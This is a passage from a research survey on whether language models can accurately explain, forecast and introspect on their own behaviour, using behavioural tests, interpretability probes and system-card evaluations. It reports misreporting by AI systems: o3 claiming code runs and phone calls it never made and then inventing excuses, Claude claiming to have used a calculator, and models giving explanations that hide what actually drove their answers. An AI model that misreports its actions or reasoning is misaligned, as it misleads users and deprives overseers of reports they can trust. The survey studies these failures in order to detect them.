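A model asked whether it can fix a bug may give only a percentage. Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning when they collected forecasts on short coding tasks, so there was no chain of thought to examine. Even when a model writes reasons for a forecast, it may not need them, because it can produce a plausible percentage in a single pass through the network. Forecasts are similar in this way to the easy questions, on which written reasoning mattered least. This is an inference from other kinds of task, and the experiments above did not measure it.

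The hint test could be adapted to measure how a false note about a model's record affects its forecasts of its own performance. An evaluator would collect the model's forecasts for a set of coding tasks, first without the note and then with it, and have the model attempt every task under both conditions. The invented figures below show what the results might look like.

| Note in the prompt | Average forecast | Tasks solved | Reasoning that cites the note |
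|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% | – |
| "You solved 9 of 10 similar tasks." | 85% | 40% | 20% |
| "You solved 1 of 10 similar tasks." | 45% | 40% | 60% |

In this example, the notes change the average forecast by 40 points without affecting what the model can do. For most of the high forecasts, the model gives reasons other than the note, such as that the task is routine string handling. Those reasons may be true of the task, but they don't explain why the forecast went up. The model also has to attempt the task, because a discouraging note might make it do worse, and a lower forecast would then be partly right.

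A model with a real record of 9 successes in 10 should take that record into account, and its forecast would probably improve. The experiment tests whether the model reports using the record. A note's effect is harder to detect in a forecast than in a multiple-choice answer, because a forecast has no option letter to switch and may vary by several points between runs. The evaluator would need many runs to establish that a note had an effect, and could rarely be sure that it had changed any one forecast.

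Existing results suggest which versions of the note to try. Gema and colleagues' findings give reason to expect that models will mention the record less often when it comes from a tool or when they have to infer it from a log of past runs. Another version could use the model's own earlier statement. Users often ask an assistant whether it can do something and later ask how confident it is, and the second reply may repeat the first. In Young's first study, models acknowledged the influence of their supposed earlier answers only 35.5% of the time, the lowest rate for any kind of hint.

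An evaluator could also edit the model's stated reasons. If a model writes "I know this library well" before forecasting 70%, the evaluator can change the sentence to "I have never seen this library" and let the model continue. If the forecast stays at 70% over many runs, and the model does not correct the altered sentence, its familiarity with the library probably had little effect on the forecast.

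Neither version tests what a model would say if the user asked afterwards why it had been so confident. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts a sentence into the model's reasoning that gives a reason to leave something, such as Einstein's name, out of the answer, and then checks whether the model will acknowledge the influence. The same method would work here, with an inserted sentence about the model's ability.

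## Tests of whether an explanation helps predict the model's other answers

A hint test works only if the model follows the hint. Newer models do so less often, and Mayne and colleagues report that Anthropic retired the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their alternative is to check whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. This doesn't depend on the model following a hint. Suppose a model that screens job applicants rejects one and explains that it ignored gender. A reader would then expect the same decision for an otherwise identical applicant of another gender, and an evaluator can check by submitting that application.

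### Normalized simulatability gain

The test needs two models. The reference model answers a question and explains its answer. The predictor model sees the question, the answer and a related question, and predicts how the reference model will answer the related one. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ is the share of correct predictions without explanations and A₁ the share with them, the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is

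NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

The numerator is the improvement, and the denominator is the largest improvement possible. These invented results show how it behaves for 20 related questions.

| Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations | NSG |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16 | (0.80 − 0.70) / 0.30 = 0.33 |
| 17 | 19 | (0.95 − 0.85) / 0.15 = 0.67 |
| 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 14 | 11 | (0.55 − 0.70) / 0.30 = −0.50 |

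The first two rows have the same raw gain, but in the second row, the predictor had only three errors left to fix. A negative score means the explanations made the predictions worse.

The result depends heavily on which related questions are chosen. If they are too far from the original, the predictor has to guess what else the model knows. If an evaluator changes one detail at a time, the new case may be impossible, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. For six of their seven datasets, Mayne and colleagues therefore paired existing records that differed in at most two features. Five of these contain real records on subjects such as heart disease and income, and one contains synthetic records of staff turnover. The seventh dataset consists of dilemmas about self-driving cars.

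### Results for 18 models

The study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions and averaged the results over five predictors. Explanations improved the predictions for every model, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
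| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The smallest models gave the least useful explanations, but above a modest size there was no clear trend. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored highest.

No explanation could reach an NSG of 100%, because models sometimes answer the same question differently on different runs. A predictor that always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would reach 78%. The model's explanations reached 36%, so randomness accounts for only part of the gap between 36% and 100%.

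The gain also depends on which model makes the predictions. Qwen 3 32B, the weakest of the five predictors, improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of 34%. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest, improved from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of 23%. Without explanations, the predictors too often predicted that the reference model would change its answer. For one of them, explanations cut the rate of such errors from 35% to 18%. An explanation could reduce these errors just by making the first answer sound well founded, whether or not it gave the real reason.

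NSG varied widely between subjects. It was 43% on diabetes and 6% on the self-driving car dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions worse (−30%).

The models also rated their confidence in each answer. Explanations were more useful when the model reported high confidence, improving predictions by 12 points compared with 4.5 points for low-confidence answers. Yet the high-confidence answers were correct less often (57% versus 68%). This pattern was consistent only among the proprietary models.

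### Explanations that mislead

The last column of the table covers highly misleading explanations (termed "egregious unfaithfulness" in the researchers' earlier summary). In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors read the explanation and predicted the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

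The 5–15% figure may overstate the harm done by explanations, because some of those predictors might have been wrong without them too. In the income questions, predictors were more likely to be misled when the two people differed in education or occupation, while differences in race, sex or age had little effect, so the figure does not mainly reflect hidden prejudice. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble explaining how they used the features most relevant to the task.

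### A model's own explanation against another model's

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even if another model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family.

| Family (top three models) | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
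| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

In every model family, a model's own explanation helped predict its other answers more than another model's explanation did, even when the other model was stronger. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet's gave several reasons, including low pay and an entry-level job. The predictors then had to predict GPT-5.2's answer to a related question about someone with more education and a longer tenure. All five were right after reading GPT-5.2's explanation and wrong after reading Sonnet's.

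The advantage is real but small. Without explanations, predictors were wrong on a little under 30% of questions, so 4.3 points of NSG is just over one percentage point of accuracy, and 1.7 points is about half a percentage point. Explanations from another model provided most of the same benefit.

The comparison also leaves two gaps. The other models explained their own decisions and were not asked to explain the reference model's. They might have done better if they had been. The substitutes also always came from other model families, so the experiment lacks the control that Song and colleagues used, very similar models, whose explanations might have worked just as well.

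### Asking what would change the answer

A more direct test of a model's knowledge of its own decisions is to ask it what change to the input would reverse one. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) had models edit a CV to reverse their own recommendation, then gave them the edited CV in a separate session. Whether the recommendation changed depended on the model and the task.

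In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne describes a stricter test of seven models on three datasets. Suppose a model rates a patient with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as high risk, and would switch to low risk at 110 or below. If it says that a pressure of 80 would change its answer, it is right, but a doctor learns little about where the switch happens. If it says 125, it is wrong, because it would still rate the patient as high risk. When the researchers asked for any change that would reverse the decision, models nearly always named one that worked, but it was often much larger than necessary. When they asked for the smallest such change, models usually named one that was too small to work. Prompting the models to consider how they would respond to each candidate change barely helped.

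Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that the edits models proposed did not always reverse their decisions, even when the models were not asked for the smallest change. To address this, they sampled several proposed edits and ran the model on each. This gives users a correct answer, but by testing the model's behavior rather than relying on its self-knowledge.

Models can also be wrong about whether a change to the prompt would affect their answers. *Would this change your answer?* showed models exam questions they had already answered with a hint in the prompt, and asked whether removing the hint would change their answer. It also asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict this from the text of the exchange alone.

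| Who judged | Answered yes when the hint mattered | Answered yes when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, about itself | 99% | 99% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, about itself | 19% | 1% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 62% | 3% |

The small Qwen model almost always answered yes, and the large one usually answered no. On a second set of questions, about everyday disputes, the small model always answered yes and the large one never did. Opus, reading the same text as an outsider, did much better, but it is also more capable, and the Qwen models answered without hidden reasoning.

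The same paper tested explanations of odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, and its results are the main evidence against the positive findings. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short function in 26 of 30 replies. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made this mistake in 1 of 30. They collected many such cases and asked five predictors which edits would change a model's behaviour. Explanations from the two Qwen models, before any special training, did not improve the predictions.

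The kind of task probably explains much of the difference. A patient record lists a dozen or so possible reasons, and the explanation only has to pick out the important ones. In a long conversation, the cause may be a parameter name that neither the model nor the reader would mention. Results from structured records may therefore not hold for open-ended work.

The failures on blood pressure are easier to reconcile with the positive results. A model may be able to report that blood pressure counted against the patient without being able to identify 110 as the threshold. Such an explanation would help a predictor with many related cases, but a patient couldn't use it to work out how far their blood pressure must fall.

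### Whether the explanation is enough

An explanation can improve predictions and still leave out most of what determined the answer. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, test whether an explanation is sufficient, meaning it contains enough information to account for the output.

Suppose a model declines a loan and explains that the applicant earns less than £20,000. The evaluator gives the model this explanation and asks it to write other applications that could have led to the same explanation. The model then decides on those applications as usual. If it declines nearly all of them, the explanation was sufficient, but if it approves four out of ten, something else also mattered.

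Nguyen and colleagues have the model write the applications because the result depends on which inputs the evaluator uses. They prove that if an explanation doesn't fully determine the output, it can be sufficient for one set of inputs and insufficient for another. In a bank's files, for example, every applicant earning under £20,000 might also have unpaid debts. An explanation citing low income would then look sufficient even if the model had based its decisions on the debts. Inputs that the model itself treats as likely should be a favourable test, but explanations were still generally insufficient. Larger and more accurate models did only slightly better, if at all.

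This is consistent with the positive NSG results. Explanations that remove a third of a predictor's errors contain useful information, but two thirds of the errors remain, so the explanations could still omit many causes of the model's answers.

### Faithfulness as consistency across prompts

All of these tests compare what a model says about its behaviour with what it does on other prompts. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining faithfulness by this comparison. A description scores 0 if it is consistent with the model's behaviour and −1 if it is not. To score a chain of thought, an evaluator changes the factor that the reasoning presented as decisive and runs the model on the new prompt. For example, if the model says it declined a loan application because of the applicant's low income, but still declines after the income is doubled, the score is −1.

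The definition lets an evaluator score an explanation without knowing what happened inside the network. It also covers forecasts, since a model that states a 70% chance of success should succeed in 70% of repeated attempts. For forecasts, though, someone other than the model has to grade the attempts, because a model's answers can be consistent and still wrong.

Consistency is also too easy to achieve. A model that declines every loan and says so is consistent. Pres and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest training for helpfulness as well as consistency. Two different reasons can also fit the same behaviour. If income and postcode change together in every test, an explanation that cites either one will pass.

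*Towards Large Language Models with Self-Consistent Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the term differently, to mean agreement between the features that drove an answer and those that the explanation emphasises. On that measure, explanations of wrong answers scored about as well as explanations of right ones.

### Why advance descriptions and explanations can differ

Blandfort and Pawar found that models' advance descriptions of their own behaviour were mostly generic, whereas Mayne and colleagues found that explanations of particular decisions contain some information specific to the model. That information accounts for only about one percentage point of accuracy, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

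Blandfort and Pawar's suggestion that a network holds the information behind a single reply, but not behind a general tendency, could explain the remaining difference. A model explaining a decision about an employee can cite the short tenure rather than the low pay, but a model asked how often it gives in to pushback has no particular case to draw on. The employee predictions are also easier, because the new record differs in only two features from the one the model has just explained.

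Mayne and colleagues also mention the possibility that models learn facts about themselves during training. If so, the models' advance descriptions should benefit too, but Blandfort and Pawar saw little sign of that. Timing alone does not explain the difference either, because Mayne and colleagues varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer. In both cases, each explanation concerned a specific decision.

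Neither study compared the two kinds of description on the same behaviour. An experiment that did would use the same set of decisions in every condition and give predictors a different text in each, with all texts about the same length.

| Text given to the predictor | What it would mean if this did as well as the model's own explanation |
|---|---|
| The model's general account of how it makes such decisions, written before it sees any case | A specific case adds nothing |
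| The model's account of why a capable AI agent would give this answer | The explanation is generic |
| A near-twin's explanation of the same answer | The advantage comes from similarity |
| An outside model's attempt to explain the reference model's answer, using its past decisions | An outsider can work out the same information |

The predictors would predict both the model's answers to neighbouring cases and its overall rates across many cases. If the proposed reconciliation is right, the model's own explanation should help them more than any of the four alternatives on neighbouring cases, but give little or no advantage on overall rates.

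### "I could not do this without the search tool"

Suppose an assistant looks something up, answers correctly and says it could not have answered correctly without the search tool. An evaluator can test this claim by removing the tool and asking again. Here are invented results for three questions on which the assistant made the claim.

| Question | Correct with search | Correct without search | Was search necessary? |
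|---|---|---|---|
| Who won last week's by-election? | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Yes |
| When did a famous bridge open? | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | No |
| What was a small firm's revenue in 2019? | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Yes, but it was rarely enough |

On the second question, the assistant understated its ability. On the third, its claim is true but might leave a user too confident in the answers the assistant gives with search. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) makes the same distinction for features of an input. It asked models to name the three factors that mattered most to a decision, and the factors they named were not reliably the three strongest by either standard.

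The evaluator should tell the assistant to give its best answer even without the tool. Otherwise the assistant may decline a question it could have answered, and the test would measure its willingness to try. As in a hint test, a single run is not enough, because even removing a comma can change an answer (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026). Removing a tool also removes its description from the prompt, so the evaluator should repeat the test with several wordings.

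To find out whether the assistant's reason is informative, the evaluator can ask a predictor which of 40 other questions the assistant will answer correctly without search. Suppose the predictor predicts 28 correctly without an explanation, and 34 correctly when given the assistant's explanation that the by-election took place after its training data ends. The NSG is (0.85 − 0.70) / 0.30 = 0.5. The statement that the assistant needed search would probably help much less on its own, because it doesn't indicate which other questions need search.

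Even a score of 0.5 might not show that an assistant knows something specific to itself, since any assistant could give the same explanation about last week's news. A better test would use two assistants whose training data ends at different times, say in January and in June, and ask both about events in March. If each assistant's explanations correctly predict which of those questions it can answer without search, and the other assistant's explanations do not, then its explanations contain information about that particular model.

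## Evidence from inside the network

Behavioural tests can show that a model's explanation is wrong, but they seldom show what the model did instead. To find that out, researchers have to examine the calculations that turn a prompt into an answer. This requires full access to the network, so they study open-weight models or, if they work for a developer, that company's own models.

### Features, circuits, probes and steering

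A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A feature is a pattern in these numbers that represents something a person can recognise, such as Texas or a number ending in 5. A circuit is a group of features and the connections through which they affect each other and the model's answer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a more readable substitute for part of the network, with 30 million features, and used it to map which features had contributed to an answer. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the map showed one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features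 in the original model and switched on the ones for California, the model answered Sacramento.

That last step makes the evidence causal. Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs. If steering a feature changes the answer in the predicted way, the feature helped produce the answer. An activation probe can't establish this on its own, because it might detect "Texas" in the activations of a model that had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

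### Adding 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses two paths at once. One path approximates the sum, with features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activating a feature for sums near 92. The other finds only the last digit, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

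Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. When they traced how the model produced the answer in that conversation, they found the same two paths as before.

The last-digit feature is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a list of academic citations, it helps the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, since the volumes are counted from 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead, which shows that the feature affects the sums.

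The model gives the wrong account because it learned to explain addition separately from learning to add. It learned to explain by imitating its training text, which mostly describes the schoolbook method, while its way of adding came from whatever adjustments to the network made its answers more accurate. Nothing in that process required the explanation to match the method. Anyone who relied on the schoolbook account would also expect the wrong kind of mistake. A person who forgets to carry gets 85, but if this circuit's rough estimate came out at 101, it would presumably answer 105.

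In another of their examples, Claude had to work out the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot do directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none. The map showed no sign of a calculation, although it may have missed some of the computation. In a second version, the user claimed to have worked out the whole problem by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. Suppressing the features for that division moved its answer away from 0.8. On an easier problem that needed a square root, the model calculated the root correctly whatever answer the user suggested. The same model can therefore report a step faithfully when it is able to do it and invent one when it isn't, though two or three hand-picked problems can't establish how often this happens.

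### A familiar name

Claude 3.5 Haiku has a separate circuit that affects whether it attempts a factual question. Features that lead to replies such as "I apologize, but I cannot" are active by default in any conversation with a user. An unfamiliar name strengthens these features, while a familiar name activates "known entity" and "known answer" features that suppress them and let the model answer. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by turning the known-answer features up or down.

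| Question | Normal reply | Change to the known-answer features | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Declines | Up | Names a seemingly random sport |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Basketball | Down | Sometimes expresses uncertainty |
| Name a paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Up | Invents an answer |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a famous paper he did not write | Down | Eventually declines |

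The last row shows the circuit misfiring. Karpathy is a well-known AI researcher, and his name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal even though the model could not name one of his papers. The model then made a plausible guess, a landmark paper from his field.

The circuit responds to the name and not to the fact the user wants, so a model can report whether it knows something without checking the knowledge itself. This shortcut usually works because a name that appears often in training data usually appears with some facts about the person. It fails when the name is common but the fact is rare, and the model then gives a wrong answer confidently. A model could also decline a question about an obscure person even though it has learned the details. When a user asks whether a model knows a programming library, the model could overstate its knowledge if its training data included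 the library's name in thousands of files but very little of its documentation.

People use a similar shortcut. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites psychological research in which people used cues such as familiarity, without access to the memory itself, to judge what they could remember.

The circuit is only part of the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues had to steer the features very strongly to get these effects, and switching on the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They also leave open whether the model has any deeper awareness of what it knows.

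### Injected concepts

In the addition and Karpathy cases, the model's statements did not come from inspecting the process or knowledge they were about. To test whether a model can ever report an internal state, Lindsey created one artificially. To get a pattern for "bread", he recorded a model's activations on a request to talk about bread and subtracted its average activations on the same request with other words in place of "bread". He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its network, added the pattern to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model replied coherently, reported an injection before writing the injected word, and named the concept correctly.

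Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials when the injection was at the best strength and about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials with no injection, none of the released Claude models reported one. The injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so a general bias towards "yes" does not explain the result. A tendency to talk about the injected concept does not explain it either, because the model still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials when the prompt let it discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing.

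The model usually failed to detect the injected concept. When Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections made replies incoherent. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

Another of his experiments is closer to the accounts users ask for. He inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally said the word was an accident. When he also injected the bread pattern into the activations before that word, the model said it had meant to write it. Its account depended on an earlier internal state as well as on the text, which is some evidence of introspection. But its claim that it had meant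 to write the word was false, because the model had not written it.

Later work has reproduced the detection result in open-weight models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two very large models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used Gemma 3 27B and also tried removing the activation pattern that makes the model refuse requests. The rates for Qwen and Llama below are the highest at any layer and exclude incoherent replies.

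| Model | Reported an injection | Named it correctly | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal pattern removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The models detected injections far more often than they identified the injected concept. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is.

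The circuit in Gemma resembles the one for familiar names. By default, "gate" features push the model to answer "No". An injection activates many weaker features in earlier layers, and these features suppress the gates. When the researchers used a stronger injection but reset the gate features to their normal values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the injected concept relies on largely different parts of the network. The model could not tell injections from ordinary trials before post-training, and gained this ability when it learned from pairs of better and worse replies. The effect of removing the refusal pattern suggests that training a model to deny having thoughts can hide some of what it can detect.

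*Latent Introspection* (2026) replicated the result in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, injecting the concept only while the model read the first turn of the conversation. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, this model's rate of reporting an injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection could work.

Some researchers doubt that this is introspection, partly because steering can make a model more inclined to say yes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that in small models, injections also increased "yes" answers to questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Lederman and Mahowald found a milder effect in Qwen. At one setting where detection seemed genuine, the model also claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, though it reported injections more often than that.

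Singh and colleagues also object that Lindsey's design cannot distinguish a model that detects tampering from one that detects only strangeness, because the model's state is unusual on exactly the trials with an injection. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered the activations directly. Four open-weight models often reported these as injections, even when instructed to distinguish the prompt's influence from an injection. Singh and colleagues also point out that a simple rule could detect injections by checking for unusually large activations, which would not count as self-monitoring.

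Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found that eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters could not report whether a run had been altered. Across 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, their reports had an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. An activation probe could tell the same kinds of run apart with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another. A third model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence in that answer was lower after an alteration (AUROC 0.647). These models may have failed where others succeeded because they are smaller, but Ferrara also used different alterations and questions.

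The positive results support the modest conclusion that some large models can sometimes report that their processing is unusual. A model would need much more than this to report which of several ordinary considerations determined its answer.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning ends

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used activation probes to find out when a model's answer becomes readable, testing two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions. The probe learned to predict the model's final choice by combining information from all the tokens written so far. For comparison, a second language model read the same unfinished reasoning and judged whether it had settled on an option.

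On MMLU, whose questions mostly test recall, the probe predicted the final answer well from the start, long before the second model could find it in the text. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from the first step onward. In one of these responses, the model wrote that it needed to recall a historical term and went through the four options three times, while the probe's prediction never changed. Boppana and colleagues call this kind of reasoning performative.

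The probe's accuracy started near chance on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For DeepSeek-R1, it then rose at almost the same rate as the accuracy of the model reading the text. The two rates differed more for GPT-OSS, so some of that model's reasoning may have been performative even on hard questions.

A long deliberation on an easy question is therefore weak evidence that the model was uncertain. Its wording is still somewhat informative, because backtracking, sudden realisations and second thoughts were about half as common in responses where the probe was confident throughout. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident would have saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU while keeping 97% of the accuracy.

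When a probe can read an answer from a model's activations, the model has not necessarily decided on that answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that a model's activations must contain an option's name just before the model writes it, so a probe may be detecting the next word rather than a decision. They tested a small Qwen model on artificial puzzles, at the moment before it first mentioned a wrong candidate. A probe trained to read the upcoming name was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing. A probe trained to read the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing.

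They also replaced the activations before one candidate's name with the activations before another's. The model then wrote the other candidate's name 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases.

This doesn't overturn the results on MMLU. Han and colleagues used a probe like Boppana's on another Qwen model and similar questions, and they could predict the final answer well before the model had mentioned any option. Boppana and colleagues also cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer, and the early answers often matched the final ones. So the models could often have answered early, but neither method shows that they had stopped considering alternatives.

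### Predicting success from hidden states

An answer probe predicts what a model will answer, whether or not that answer is correct. On 102 questions that the second Qwen model got wrong, Han's probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time. Predicting whether the model will be right requires a correctness probe, which is trained on examples labelled right or wrong.

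The P(IK) measure of Kadavath and colleagues was an early version of this approach. Later, in a 2025 paper cited by Boppana and colleagues, Afzal and colleagues found that before a chain of thought is complete, the model's activations contain information about whether it will succeed.

The final answer is often predictable from the start. Du and colleagues, who restarted models from each step of their reasoning, also counted the responses in which a restart from any step, including the first, would probably reach the correct answer. In a small Qwen model working on maths problems, extended reasoning raised the share of such responses from 24% to 61%. Wrong answers were harder to predict, and even with extended reasoning, only 12% of incorrect responses were likely from the start to end in the particular wrong answer they gave. Restarts measure behaviour, so these results show that a good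 early prediction is possible, but not that the network contains one.

Models' self-reports appear to leave out some of the information in their activations. In Kadavath's study, P(IK) was informative, but training a model to state its confidence in words brought no major gains. Ferrara's comparison is more direct because the probe and the model were tested on the same alterations, but it concerned tampering rather than success. The coding agents' overconfident forecasts come from other models and much longer tasks, so they aren't comparable with the probe scores.

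A probe also has an unfair advantage because it learns from many labelled examples, while the model gets none. After being fine-tuned on such examples, one model in Ferrara's study could report alterations almost perfectly.

A correctness probe may also succeed without detecting anything about the model's own knowledge, because the wording of a question often shows how hard it is. Ashuach and colleagues found that probes on another model's activations usually predicted success about as well as probes on the model's own. Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which models had to predict labels derived from their own activations. They found that simple classifiers trained only on the input, before the network had processed it, did as well as the models or better. A correctness probe should outperform a similar classifier before anyone treats it as evidence of self-knowledge. A developer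 who only wants a warning of likely failure can use the probe either way.

Internal signals can be wrong too. On the Karpathy question, the known-answer features were active although the model did not have the answer, so a probe that relied on them would have made the same mistake. But the features were weaker than for Michael Jordan, so a probe might have detected some doubt that did not appear in the reply.

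### Gaps in the picture

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from those successes. Their maps also leave out how the model decides which earlier words to draw on. For instance, they can show the model working backwards from the user's answer of 4, but not why it used that answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku is two years old, and newer models may add numbers or recognise gaps in their knowledge differently.

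A negative result may come from a limitation of the method. Simple probes that read one token at a time performed near chance on the same activations from which Boppana's more elaborate probe read the answer. Steering can also miss a component that the model uses, because other parts of the network sometimes compensate when researchers disable it (Ferrara calls this the Hydra effect).

Even when a probe finds information in a model, the model may not use it. Han and colleagues tried to test this by steering a model along the direction their probe had learned, towards a different answer. The answer did not change in any of 400 cases. Either the model was not using that direction or the steering was too crude to affect the answer, and they drew no conclusion.

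The traced circuits involve short replies, for which most of the relevant information is in the prompt or the network. An agent's chance of finishing a job that takes hours depends partly on files it has not yet opened and errors it has not yet made, and reading its activations at the start could not reveal those.

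## What released systems say about their tools, actions and limits

Most users of a language model cannot examine its activations, but they can often check its statements against a log of what it did. False claims about tools and actions are therefore easier to identify than most other errors models make when describing themselves, and developers now test for them before releasing a model.

### A model that claimed to have run code

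In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, which tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model. This version had no tool for running code, but it often claimed to have run some. In one conversation, a user asked for a large random prime number, and the model gave a number that it claimed to have checked with a program. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, the model blamed a copying mistake. When asked for the correct number, it said it no longer had it because it had closed the program. In other conversations, the model claimed to have done a calculation on its own laptop, a 2021 MacBook Pro, and copied the result into the chat.

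Human testers found the first false claims. Transluce then had an automated investigator, built on another language model, hold many more conversations about similar tasks, and used software to search the transcripts for claimed actions that o3 could not have taken. Because these conversations were meant to find false claims, the results don't show how common such claims were in ordinary use. Transluce also compared several OpenAI models and found that the reasoning models were more likely than the others to claim falsely that they had used a code tool.

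Transluce suggested several causes, some of which could affect any language model. For instance, human raters may prefer a confident reply to an admission that the model can't do something. Other causes are more specific to reasoning models. Training that rewards only a correct final answer doesn't reward a model for admitting that it couldn't check its work. A model that often had a code tool during training may also act as if it still has one. And because the model's hidden reasoning was no longer in the conversation when the user asked a follow-up question, the model had to explain the number without seeing how it had come up with it.

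The missing reasoning could explain the invented excuses but not the original claim, because the model still had its reasoning available when it made that claim. Transluce offered all of these as hypotheses and did not test them against each other.

Users described similar behaviour after o3's release, and the blogger thezvi collected several of their complaints in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*. One user was looking for somewhere to get oatmeal, and o3 claimed to have made multiple phone calls in eight seconds to confirm details it had made up. Another asked for the source of a statistic about Fulbright scholarships, and o3 cited private chats and in-person conversations.

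### OpenAI's tests for missing tools and false reports

When developers release a model, they publish its evaluation results in a system card. OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra includes two tests of whether models describe their tools and actions accurately. In the first, models work on coding tasks, and the evaluator checks whether the final message misleads the user, for example by describing an action the model never took, a tool it never had, or background work that isn't happening. In the second, a model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge that it couldn't search.

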